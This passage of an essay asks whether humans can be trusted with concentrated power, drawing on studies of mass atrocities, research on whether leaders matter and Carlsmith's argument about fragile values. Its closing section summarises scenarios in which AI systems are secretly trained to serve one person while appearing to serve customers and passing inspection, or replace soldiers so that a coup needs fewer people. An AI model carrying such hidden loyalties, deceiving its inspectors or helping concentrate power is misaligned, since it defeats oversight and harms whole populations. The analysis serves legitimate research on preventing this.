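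One reply to these worries is that people who want to do great harm are usually bad at it. The Swedish register supports this. Among the people with 11 or more violent convictions, 60% had received a hospital diagnosis of a drug or alcohol disorder, and they averaged 51 convictions for other crimes. Few of them could have kept a complicated plot secret for years. Anderson and colleagues also found that selfishness loses people goodwill, which anyone who relies on helpers needs.

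Even a group with money and trained scientists can fail. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill huge numbers of people with anthrax and nerve gas. Its anthrax was a harmless strain, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway initially killed 13 people, though it injured thousands.

Suppose that 1% of the world's eight billion people, surely far too high a figure, were willing to cause a catastrophe. That would be 80 million people. If one in a thousand of them had the skill, and one in a thousand of those had the patience and the allies, only 80 would remain. But if a new technology made the skill unnecessary, there would be 80,000. These obstacles are therefore reassuring only as long as mass killing stays difficult, which depends on technology rather than human goodness.

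It is also less reassuring about people trusted with dangerous equipment. Lubitz needed no allies, his plan took about ten minutes once he was alone, and flight instructors had taught him the skills he needed. It is hardly reassuring at all about anyone who has fought their way to the top of a government, because people who lack skill, allies or patience seldom get that far.

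## What mass atrocities show about leaders and followers

A ruler can't kill a million people alone. Others have to draw up the lists, drive the trucks and fire the guns. If a few abnormal rulers forced these helpers to take part, most people could still be as decent as they seem in daily life. It is harder to believe most people are that decent if the helpers were ordinary people who could have said no.

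### The ten worst events since 1800

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) lists 116 events of deliberate mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten deadliest killed 181 million people, or 68% of the total, so an explanation of mass killing that doesn't fit those ten leaves most of the deaths unexplained.

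They call an ideology fanatical if it combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. In their judgment, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten events, including the Taiping Rebellion in China, the Holocaust and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. The exceptions are the First World War, which they attribute mainly to rivalry between great powers, and the atrocities in Leopold II's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed.

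They also sorted the deaths by type of regime. An authoritarian regime concentrates power but leaves people some private life, while a totalitarian one tries to control nearly everything, including what people believe.

| Who did the killing | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *By regime:* totalitarian | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian | 76 million | 30% |
| Democratic | Under 8 million | Under 3% |
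| *By motive:* fanatical | 174 million | 69% |
| Not fanatical | 40 million | 16% |
| Neither label | 39 million | 15% |

These percentages are shares of 253 million deaths, not the full 266 million. According to a footnote, the breakdown covers only events with more than 500,000 deaths. I calculated the last row by subtraction, and it presumably contains events with mixed or unclear motives.

Fanatics caused 138 million of the 153 million deaths under totalitarian regimes, or 90%, but only 36 million of the other 100 million deaths. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a regime counts as totalitarian only if it imposes an ideology on everyone. But Althaus and his co-authors argue that the fanaticism came before the regimes. Hitler set out his racial theories and his case for violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power, and Lenin was calling for a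 "war of extermination" in 1906. This supports Acton's suspicion that some people who gain great power were already dangerous. It doesn't mean that anyone could have identified them in advance, since many people advocate violence in writing and never hurt anybody.

### What the count leaves out

Althaus and his co-authors point out that they aren't historians and that many of their classifications are debatable. The death tolls are also uncertain. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, puts the number of civilians killed in organised campaigns since 1900 at 80 to 200 million.

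The most important decision in compiling the list was to leave out famines that nobody intended, on the grounds that deliberate killing reveals more about what people want. The list includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse, but not the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million people, or the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million.

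One reader objected that it is circular to select deliberate killings and then find fanaticism behind them. An author replied in the comments that people also kill deliberately for money or territory, so the result could have been different. That seems right, and adding the Chinese and Indian famines wouldn't change the result much. If we count all of the Chinese deaths and none of the Indian ones as fanatical, fanaticism's share falls from 69% to about 66%.

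Leaving out famines matters more for the human alignment problem, because people who are merely indifferent can also do terrible things with power. China kept exporting grain in 1959 and 1960 while its peasants starved. A ruler who lets this happen may not want anyone to die, but he clearly can't be trusted with people's lives. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, which suggests that indifferent rulers act more responsibly when the hungry can hold them accountable.

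The starting date also matters. A reader commenting on the article argued that the worst atrocities in history were the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism, and that both happened because one side was much stronger. He thought just as many people would have died without ideology. An author answered that Genghis Khan may have believed heaven had promised him the world, and that a large imbalance of power can prevent wars because the weaker side gives in. The reader replied that even a kind power may not stay kind, so it is safer to spread power out.

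I think the reader has a point about the period before 1800. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, mostly before that date, and most of the traders wanted money rather than a purified world. The category of fanaticism is also rather broad. Althaus and his co-authors describe even their two exceptions as partly fanatical, because of colonial racism in the Congo and nationalism in the First World War. If ordinary racism and nationalism count, it is hard to think of a large atrocity without some fanaticism.

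Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, combines the two views. His model starts from the wish to take territory and adds a sense of identity that affects how much people care about those outside their group. In data for 1800 to 2020, religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. On this view, greed motivates atrocities, and a division into "us" and "them" reduces the sympathy that would otherwise restrain people.

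Fanatics don't seem to be especially rare. Althaus and his co-authors estimate, very roughly, that there are 500 million to 1 billion fanatics, or 6% to 12% of humanity. The estimate is based mostly on surveys about support for violence, many of them 10 to 20 years old. Even if the true number is a tenth of that, almost none of these people will ever kill anyone. An atrocity also needs somebody to organise it.

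### Were the dictators unusually cruel?

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were fanatics who also had very strong dark traits, which it calls malevolence. Stalin turned on old friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners. Mao reportedly enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the men who tried to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and ordered their deaths filmed. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, claimed that Hitler watched the film repeatedly.

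The enjoyment is the most revealing part. A ruler who only feared losing power, like the men in Hobbes's lawless world, would have a reason to kill his rivals but no reason to watch the film.

But nobody gave these men a personality test, and the evidence often comes from people with something to gain. Speer spent the years after the war trying to distance himself from Hitler. Some of the stories about Mao come from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday that many historians of China consider one-sided.

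Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge that biographers may look harder for cruelty in rulers who caused disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 dictators killed huge numbers of people, and that half of the mass killers and half of the others were malevolent. If biographers noticed malevolence in 90% of the malevolent mass killers but only 30% of the other malevolent dictators, they would describe 45% of all the mass killers as malevolent and only 15% of the others. Malevolence would seem to roughly triple the risk of mass killing, even though it had no effect.

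The same problem affects good reputations. To show that personality matters, Althaus and Baumann list some powerful rulers who seem to have been more benevolent, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Marcus Aurelius. Marcus left behind a book of humane philosophy, but the Roman historian Cassius Dio wrote that he wanted to exterminate the Iazyges, a people on the Danube. If Dio's history were our only source, Marcus might be listed among the malevolent rulers instead.

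Their case doesn't depend entirely on diagnosis, though. They claim that bad rulers do harm beyond what the economy, institutions and ideology of the time would have caused. Researchers can test whether rulers matter at all without knowing anything about their personalities.

### Deaths that nobody planned

Countries often change leaders because something has already gone wrong. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* mentions, for example, that coups are less likely when the economy is growing. If growth improves after a coup, the new leader may have caused it, or the slump may have been ending anyway.

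Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of these deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. If leaders don't affect growth, it should change no more after these deaths than at other times.

Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* reports that economic growth varied 31% more after leaders' deaths than one would normally expect. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where few people can restrain a leader, while democracies seemed insulated. The estimates imply that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which would make the economy about 16% larger after a decade than it would otherwise be.

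We would expect this difference between autocracies and democracies if constraints work, because a minister or a court can block a good leader's plans as well as a bad one's. But the sample included only 22 deaths of leaders in democracies, so Jones and Olken could have missed a smaller effect there.

They also tested for any change in growth, for better or worse. A 2004 draft by Jones and Olken claimed that growth tends to improve after autocrats die, but the published abstract doesn't repeat this. As *Leader Value Added* points out, finding that leaders matter in general tells us little about any particular leader.

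In a later study, the two economists compared successful and failed assassination attempts on world leaders between 1875 and 2004. Luck often decides whether an assassin succeeds. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. Successful assassinations of autocrats lead, on average, to lasting moves toward democracy, according to Jones (quoted in Kellogg School of Management, 2008).

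Neither study measured mass killing, so they support only part of the argument about malevolent dictators. The aftermath of Stalin's death on 5 March 1953 is closer evidence, though it is only one case. Within five weeks, his successors had announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners. They had also dropped the case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors whom the secret police had tortured into confessing to a plot. The party, its ideology and nearly all its officials were the same as before, and several of the new leaders had signed death lists for Stalin in the 1930s. They remained dictators and sent tanks against Hungary three years later, but they never killed on his scale. Stalin himself seems to have made an enormous difference, although his subordinates had been willing to do what he wanted.

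### Major Trapp's offer

The best evidence about such subordinates concerns Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men. Most were middle-aged, came from Hamburg and were too old for the army. On 13 July 1942 the battalion drove to Józefów, a town in occupied Poland, with orders to send the Jewish men who could work to a labour camp and to shoot the women, the children, the old and the sick.

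Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, wept over the order. Holocaust Historical Society's *German Police Battalion 101* describes how he assembled the men at dawn, explained the task and offered to excuse any older men who did not feel able to do it. One man stepped forward at once, and others followed. About a dozen accepted in all, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Ordinary Men*, Christopher Browning's book on the battalion. The battalion shot about 1,500 people that day.

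More men dropped out once the shooting started, or found ways to avoid it. In *Ordinary Men*, Browning (1992) estimates that perhaps 10% of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20%, never became killers. Over the next 16 months, the battalion shot at least 38,000 Jews and put about 45,000 more on trains to the death camp at Treblinka.

Men who refused to kill faced only minor consequences. One officer, Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann, refused from the start to take part in shootings and wrote to his superiors about it. According to LitCharts' study guide to *Ordinary Men*, he eventually asked to go back to Hamburg and got his transfer. Other men who refused put up with insults and unpleasant duties. Browning writes that in hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant had been able to document a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

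He thinks the men killed mainly because of pressure from their comrades and, in some cases, concern for their careers. A man who stepped out left his share of a horrible job to the others, and looked weak or as if he thought himself better than them. Many of those who did refuse said they were too weak to shoot, which avoided suggesting that their comrades were doing wrong. The men felt accountable to one another, but not to anyone who might speak for the victims.

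Browning's evidence comes mostly from interrogations in the 1960s, when the men were suspects or witnesses in a murder investigation. Many claimed they hadn't heard Trapp's offer or couldn't remember it. They also had good reason to hide any hatred of Jews and blame peer pressure instead, because German law treated killing from a base motive as murder. The number of killers is therefore more certain than their motives.

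### Goldhagen's rival explanation

In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same records to argue that the men killed because they believed in what they were doing. He thought most Germans of the time shared an "eliminationist" anti-Semitism, a conviction that Jews were a deadly danger and that Germany had to get rid of them, so the men needed only permission to kill. He pointed to cruelty that nobody had ordered, and to policemen who posed for photographs with their victims.

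This cruelty is hard to explain by peer pressure alone. But if the killing had required a specifically German hatred, people without it would have refused to take part, and many did not. Lithuanians, Ukrainians and others joined in. Browning later drew attention to 14 men from Luxembourg who served in the battalion. They seem to have behaved much like the rest, though the evidence is rather thin. German forces also killed huge numbers of people who weren't Jewish, including disabled Germans and about three million Soviet prisoners of war, most of whom died of hunger, disease and exposure.

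Both accounts are discouraging about human goodness. Browning's implies that people who would never have chosen to kill can do so to avoid embarrassment, while Goldhagen's implies that a whole country of apparently good neighbours had values that made them content to see other people dead. Goldhagen's account would at least limit the problem to societies with such beliefs, but it also implies that those beliefs had spread through a modern, educated country.

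Leader Maynard takes a position between them. He thinks ideology is essential to mass killing but works mostly by exploiting ordinary ideas about safety and duty. The people in charge describe the victims as dangerous and guilty, deny that they belong to the community, and praise killing them as a hard but soldierly task. Someone persuaded of this can shoot a family and believe he is protecting his own people.

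Leader Maynard also rejects the idea that people are violent by nature. He notes that most wars and upheavals do not involve mass killings, and that organisations that commit them sometimes try to keep out sadists and psychopaths. His claim that soldiers often struggle to fire at the enemy has weaker support. It draws on a tradition going back to the American writer S. L. A. Marshall, who reported that no more than a quarter of US infantrymen fired their weapons in combat, but historians have not found the data behind that figure.

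### Many hands

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, a dependence this report calls *many hands*. Leader Maynard reports that even the most powerful totalitarian regimes needed a good deal of willing help, and that only a small minority of those who killed in atrocities over the past century did so reluctantly and under threat of death.

In August 1991 some Soviet leaders tried to seize power and did not get that help. The head of the KGB, the defence minister and several others held President Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea, declared an emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, climbed onto one of the tanks and called for a general strike, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the Russian parliament. The plotters planned to storm the building, but officers of Alpha, a KGB special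 unit, were unwilling to lead the attack, some army commanders stalled, and a few tank crews changed sides. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles, but the assault never took place. On the third day the defence minister withdrew his troops, and the coup collapsed.

Conscience may not explain this refusal, since members of the same unit had helped to storm the television tower in Vilnius that January, when Soviet forces killed 14 civilians. Gorbachev later denied having ordered the attack, and the soldiers took much of the blame. By August they had reason to fear being blamed again, and it wasn't clear which side would win. After the coup failed, everyone also had an interest in remembering their refusal as firm.

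The need for many people to carry out orders restrained leaders much less in Beijing in 1989. When China's leaders decided to use the army against protesters, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops into the city. The authorities removed him and later sent him to prison. Other officers led his troops in his place, and these troops and units from distant provinces killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

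The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how groups that are almost identical in character can behave in opposite ways. Imagine 100 soldiers who are ordered to commit a massacre, each of whom will refuse once he sees enough others refuse. The first needs no one to go before him, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first soldier's refusal persuades the second, whose refusal persuades the third, until all 100 have refused. But if the second soldier needed to see two refusals instead of one, nobody would follow the first, and the other 99 would carry out the order.

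This is why rulers work hard to keep people from learning what others think. The crowd outside the parliament in Moscow showed hesitant soldiers that they would not be alone if they disobeyed. Under Stalin, it was dangerous to sound out even a close friend. He had two successive heads of his secret police shot, though each had controlled thousands of armed men.

Rulers can also make taking part in killing easier to accept. After Józefów, commanders gave much of the shooting to auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war, while the men of Battalion 101 emptied ghettos and guarded trains. Fewer of the men then had to look at the people they were helping to kill or decide whether to refuse.

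Rulers need many people to carry out mass atrocities, and counting refusals probably understates how much this protects potential victims, because a ruler who expects disobedience may never give the order. But the protection depends on whether followers care about the victims. In 1941, Hitler halted the central programme for gassing disabled patients after families and churchmen, most famously Bishop Clemens von Galen, protested against the murders. Historians disagree about how much the protests influenced him, and the killing continued more quietly in hospitals. Still, he had reason to worry about Germans whose relatives were dying, whereas there was no comparable public protest on behalf of the Jews.

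### Are most people nice, then?

Most people don't become killers, even during a genocide. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the killing in Rwanda in 1994, or roughly one in six Hutu men of working age. This is a shocking number for a crime committed with machetes against neighbours. About five in six did not take part, but they couldn't, or didn't, stop the others from killing at least half a million people in about a hundred days.

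The claim that "most people are nice" holds up if it means that few people would start a massacre on their own, but not if it means that most would refuse to take part in one. The men of Battalion 101 had lived in Hamburg for decades without shooting anyone, and many found the first day of killing sickening. Even though Trapp gave them an unusually easy way out, at least four in five eventually killed. We can't apply that figure to people in general, since these were policemen in a racist dictatorship at war, but Milgram's results suggest that this kind of obedience isn't confined to Nazi Germany.

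Catastrophic harm has usually needed both rare people to plan it and ordinary people to carry it out. The ordinary people mostly don't hate the victims as much as their leaders do. Removing either group could prevent a massacre, but relying on followers to refuse is risky, and they would be no check on a ruler who could replace them with machines.

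## Whether human values would stay close if one person ruled everything

A ruler who had machines in place of soldiers and officials would not need anyone's cooperation. Suppose an ordinary, decent person held that position and controlled everything people might ever build, on Earth or beyond it. The most unsettling argument against trusting her assumes only that her values differ slightly from other people's, not that she is cruel or that power would corrupt her.

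### Ann, Bob and the experience machine

Ann and Bob both want people to be happy. Ann cares only about how much pleasure they feel. Bob also wants the pleasure to come from real events, so he multiplies the amount of pleasure by the share that comes from real events. The numbers below are invented.

| Life | Pleasure | Share from real events | Ann's score | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and lonely | 2 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
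| Steady job, a few friends | 6 | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| Loving family, absorbing work | 9 | 100% | 9 | 9 |
| The same, plus a lot of video games | 10 | 95% | 10 | 9.5 |
| A machine that feeds perfect experiences into the brain | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 0 |

Ann and Bob rank the first four lives in the same order, and nobody can yet live the fifth. If Bob judged Ann by her opinions about ordinary lives, he would vote for her. But if she ruled everything, she would put everyone into the machines out of kindness, and by Bob's standards nothing of value would be left.

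Goodhart's law is roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The version that applies to Ann and Bob is *extremal Goodhart*, in which two measures agree in ordinary cases but diverge when someone pushes one of them to its maximum. Carlsmith explains that someone who optimises very hard searches a far larger range of possibilities than anyone has lived through, and a correlation from the familiar range may not hold in the rest. If it disappears completely, hearing that a world is perfect by Ann's standards gives Bob no information about how good it is by his own. He should expect it to be about as worthless as a random arrangement of matter.

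The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that moral ideas in general can agree in ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), he points out that people learn what "happiness" means from cases where a good quality of life and cheerful feelings go together. One person may come to use the word for quality of life and another for cheerful feelings, and they won't notice until they meet a case with only one of the two. Likewise, a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, and a religious believer agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. But Alexander writes that the utilitarian's principle, taken to the limit, leads to a universe full of rats on heroin, and the believer's to spending all our time singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

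Such a split requires more than imperfect agreement. Suppose that Ann's and Bob's scores for possible worlds both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.9 that holds even at the extremes. Ann's favourite out of a billion worlds would be about 6 standard deviations above average by her scores and about 5.4 above average by Bob's. Their values would split this way only if the correlation broke down among the highest-scoring worlds, and Carlsmith says that people who make this argument need to explain much more about when and why that happens.

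Yudkowsky's answer is that value is *fragile*, meaning that losing a single ingredient can make a future worthless. In his example, a mind that never got bored might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Bob's values are fragile because he multiplies his scores, so a single zero makes the total zero. If he added instead, and gave five extra points to a life that was entirely real, he would score the family life at 14 and the machine at 1,000. He would slightly regret losing reality but be delighted with everything else. Nobody knows how closely real people's values resemble multiplication, and people may never have had to find out.

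The AI researcher Katja Grace has objected to the examples writers use to argue that human values are fragile. Faces could be called fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks human, yet software that learns to draw faces from photographs almost never leaves out the nose. Similarly, the values one person absorbs from others may be slightly off in many places without missing any essential part.

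### The argument in "An even deeper atheism"

Yudkowsky and others developed these ideas to explain the danger from AI, and Carlsmith applies them to people. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some agent will eventually have enough power to shape the whole future, and will push it as far as possible toward what that agent values most.
2. Under that much pressure, small differences in values lead to enormous differences in results. A future that is ideal by one set of values is almost worthless by another that differs slightly.
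3. People's values differ at least slightly, and would still differ on reflection, after people had learned more, thought longer and resolved their inner conflicts.
4. Therefore, by any one person's standards, a future shaped by almost anyone else would be nearly worthless, and in that respect about as bad as one shaped by an alien AI.

The standard example of such an AI is one that turns the galaxy into paperclips, so Carlsmith asks whether most humans are "paperclippers relative to each other".

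Carlsmith has some evidence for the third premise among his friends. Yudkowsky thinks the future would have lost something essential if people lived blissfully in experience machines, or if minds endlessly repeated the best experience, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with such futures. Another example is the split between classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering. The two groups read the same blogs and often support the same charities. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it to contain nobody.

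Carlsmith jokingly extends this reasoning to Ann's own future self, and the joke shows how strange the conclusion becomes. Ann's values may shift after she reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion, so she can't safely leave the future to the Ann of next year. On this view, she should seize power immediately, before she changes.

He explores the argument without endorsing it. He finds every premise questionable, but he thinks anyone who uses the first two to show that AI is dangerous has to explain why those two don't show that most humans are dangerous too.

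### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

The most direct reply is to reject the third premise. People have similar brains and bodies and grow up in overlapping cultures, so perhaps they would reach much the same values if they reflected well enough. Ann might study philosophy for a thousand years and conclude that reality matters after all. Yudkowsky once suggested that even a psychopath shares a moral outlook with the rest of us if he would, fully informed, choose to take a pill that cured him. Yudkowsky allowed that some psychopaths might refuse the pill.

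Carlsmith calls the convergence of human values a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". His doubt comes from Yudkowsky's own account of how an AI's values could go wrong. A builder who wrongly believes that a bridge will hold soon learns otherwise, but someone who decides that only pleasure matters can live by that rule consistently without any fact refuting it. Reflection can remove contradictions from a person's values, but many different sets of values are consistent. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument applies only to machines. Humans start out closer to one another than to an AI, but nobody has shown that they start out close enough for their values to converge.

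The path that reflection takes may also affect its conclusions. Suppose two students with the same opinions read the same two philosophy books in opposite orders. Each is convinced by the first book and reads the second as a collection of mistakes. Both have reflected honestly, but they now disagree. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* similarly notes that reflection might never settle, or might have more than one possible result, which is a problem for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want on reflection. Carlsmith mentions the hope that people who reflected would notice and correct for such accidents, but he considers this another convenient assumption.

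Selfishness is a more familiar obstacle. Two complete egoists could agree on every fact and argument and still each want the palace for themselves. This matters less if selfish wishes take few resources to satisfy. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and a ruler who wanted every luxury for herself, her family and her friends would hardly use up one of them. What happened to the rest would depend on her weaker preferences, such as a mild wish for strangers to be happy. But some selfish wishes have no natural limit. A ruler who wants to be richer than any rival, or to have everyone worship her, may always find a use for more stars.

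One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested a better reason for optimism, which doesn't require people to agree. Ann may want Bob to have what Bob wants. If so, she would ask him before putting him into a machine, and he would say no. Their values can't drift far apart in practice, because what she wants for him depends on what he wants.

This is how kind people treat friends whose tastes puzzle them. But the reply depends on how committed the ruler is to treating people this way, and kind people make exceptions. Loving parents don't let a toddler decide whether to be vaccinated. A ruler with superhuman advisers might come to see all adults the way parents see toddlers, and give Bob what he would want if he were wiser by her standards.

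### What Wei Dai calls human safety problems

A ruler's values could also go wrong because no one has tested them in such conditions. The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), notes that machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and sees no reason to expect human values to differ. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a passage comparing a human to a badly designed AI, full of security holes, that counts as safe only because it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

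Dai once illustrated the problem with a computer game. A player with an extremely powerful computer finds that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. May he switch it off? Does it help if he saves the game first, even if he never means to restart it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy of the game across the galaxy? Leaving the game on isn't clearly the safe choice, because the computer might do far more good if he used it for something else. Most people have no reliable feelings about such cases, and whoever ruled the future would have to decide them constantly.

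Another writer on AI replied to Dai that reflection is the more dangerous part of human nature, and that instincts keep it in check. Someone with a grand theory of society may conclude that an entire class of people should be killed, and a gut feeling that this is wrong may be all that stops them. Dai came to think that reasoning and instinct should each check the other. This is sensible advice, but instinct can be a weak check, since many of the policemen at Józefów felt sick and carried on shooting.

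Dai also worries that AI systems could unintentionally damage people's values. Even a system trying to help might present its owner with new situations and clever arguments faster than she could sensibly respond to them. A ruler would be more exposed to this than anyone, since her advisers would be machines and nobody could make her slow down.

In *Morality is Scary* (2021), Dai questions whether most people would reflect on their values at all. He thinks, drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, that people mostly adopt whatever values earn respect in their group, and that groups compete by making those values more extreme. Philosophers, by contrast, tend to imagine that others are unsure about morality and want to work out the truth. If Dai is right, extrapolating someone's values could mean extrapolating a contest for status. His account is speculative, and it fits badly with the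 Dutch residents who posted back a stranger's money when no one was watching, though it does fit the fanatical movements that caused so many of the deaths in the worst atrocities.

Another reader of Carlsmith's essay said they wouldn't trust even themselves with unlimited power, because they only know how to reflect in the company of equals. People usually discover that their worst ideas are bad when someone they respect laughs or argues back. An absolute ruler would have no equals, so the case for letting her reflect before acting assumes that she could reflect well alone, though people have so far done it together.

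### Butchers, bakers and rulers

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett and Steven Byrnes, who both write about AI, disagreed over why people with different values get along now. Barnett thinks most economic and political life runs on self-interest, which for him includes concern for family and friends. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's and baker's regard for their own interest. If people stopped caring about strangers, he argues, charitable giving might fall from perhaps 3% of GDP to nothing, but people would still trade and obey the law, because cheats usually get caught and lose their trading partners.

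Byrnes replies that people generally care about one another intrinsically. He says that roughly one person in a hundred treats others purely transactionally, and that these few already do a lot of damage. If 90% of people were like that, he expects it would be a catastrophe, because any business relies on employees and partners who follow the rules when nobody is looking.

The returned wallets and honest dice reports support Byrnes, but Barnett can point to the free riders who paid once others could punish them.

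Their disagreement matters most for someone who doesn't need to trade. Barnett's baker behaves well because he wants customers, and an absolute ruler with machines to bake her bread has no such reason. So if Barnett is right about ordinary life, we can learn little from it about how people would rule. Barnett was making a different point, that living among many people with different values does a person no harm. His argument works well for a society of traders, but much less well once one of them can take what she likes.

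### Sharing the future

Perhaps a ruler could do a lot of good before any disagreement arose. When Geoffrey Miller asked which humans an AI should be aligned with, one reader answered that the world could be better in ways that would please almost everyone. The reader's example was that an AI should save someone who is dying of cancer. Miller accepted this in principle but thought that agreement was hard to find in practice. He pointed out that many people believe death from old age is natural and good, and that some groups want humanity to die out.

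The reader seems right about cancer. Miller's examples show that no improvement would please everybody, but the claim was only that a cure would please almost everybody. However, curing diseases and ending hunger would take a tiny part of what an absolute ruler controlled. She would still have to decide what to do with the remaining stars, and the argument about fragile values is mainly about those.

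William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take up that question in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Forethought published in 2025. In one essay they argue that a future free of obvious evils could still fall far short of the best that people could achieve, because a single moral mistake, for instance about how to treat digital minds, might lose most of the value. Like Bob, they suspect that the ingredients of a good future multiply together. With six ingredients, a civilization that got each one 80% right would reach only about 26% of the possible value (0.8⁶).

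A second essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, is doubtful that most people would both come to see what is best and be moved to pursue it. Even if there are moral truths, a person could recognise them and not care very much. The essay is more hopeful about compromise among people who still disagree.

Suppose Ann wants the galaxies full of happy beings and Bob wants them full of beautiful landscapes. If either one ruled alone, the ruler would get 100% of what they wanted and the other would get nothing. Choosing the ruler by coin toss would therefore give each an expected 50%, and dividing the galaxies in half would be no better. But if they filled all the galaxies with happy beings in beautiful landscapes, each might get 90%, and both would prefer that to any fair gamble. Bob could get this compromise without convincing Ann of anything, as long as he had something to bargain with.

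An absolute ruler has no reason to make this bargain. She may also lack a concern that turns out to be important. If one person in a thousand has that concern, a randomly chosen ruler has a 0.1% chance of sharing it, but if everyone had some power, about eight million people would share it and could trade for what they cared about. MacAskill and Moorhouse see threats as a serious danger to such arrangements, because a group could gain concessions by threatening to create whatever its opponents most hate. Some respondents in six countries said they would like to see the wicked suffer forever, and people who want that could make such threats convincingly.

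### Never having to find out

None of these replies addresses the first premise, which Carlsmith ultimately thinks is the source of much of the trouble. It is frightening to imagine any agent, human or machine, becoming dictator of the universe and then optimising as hard as it can. He therefore suggests thinking of alignment less in terms of values and more in terms of the balance of power.

In Carlsmith's view, people manage to live together partly through "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what their neighbours would do as dictators, and societies have arranged things this way on purpose. For example, one man might want to abolish religion while his neighbour wants to make his own religion compulsory. Each might be appalled by the world the other would create, but they can get along partly because neither will ever create it. Creighton suspected much the same about religious and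 political tolerance.

This makes the human alignment problem look more manageable. If coexistence required everyone to share the same ideals, it would have failed long ago. A constitution only needs to keep people with different ideals from gaining total control over one another.

Carlsmith warns that a balance of power isn't enough either. He imagines a world shared by many AI systems, one of which wants staples and another thumbtacks. They might trade and keep the peace without a dictator, but there might be no people. Those who care about human beings need enough power to protect them, though not enough to rule everyone else. The strong can exclude a weak group from the bargain once they gain nothing from including it, as with Hume's imaginary creatures. *Wei Dai's Shortform* raises the possibility that advanced AI inherently favours the concentration of power and that no good solution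 exists.

### Machines in place of many hands

AI could upset the balance because it can do work that rulers have always needed people to do. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group might use AI to seize a country. The most obvious way is for a head of state to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally, which would leave no one able to stall as the officers did in Moscow in 1991.

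Someone senior at an AI company might also secretly train its systems to serve him while appearing to serve their customers. If the systems passed inspection, the army and the government might buy them, and the systems could help design later ones with the same hidden loyalty. Finally, a few people might have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or breaking into computers. To prevent this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI systems follow the law rather than any one person's orders, that outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and that no single group controls the most capable ones.

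These scenarios assume AI that can replace most of a state's human staff, and armies still consist mainly of people. But a plotter wouldn't need to replace everyone. If a coup normally takes 10,000 willing participants and machines can do the work of 9,900, he needs only 100 people, and he can choose the most fanatical.

People could lose their leverage even if nobody planned it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, a government could raise most of its money from a few AI companies and would have less to gain from healthy, educated citizens. As people lost influence in one area, they could lose it faster in others, for example if rich companies used their money to shape public opinion and the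 law.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet most rich countries treat them rather well. They can vote, they own property, and they have children who would be furious if the state let them starve. So people might keep their influence through votes and ownership after their labour had lost its value. But governments still need the work of pensioners' children, and no state has yet dealt with a whole population whose work it didn't need.

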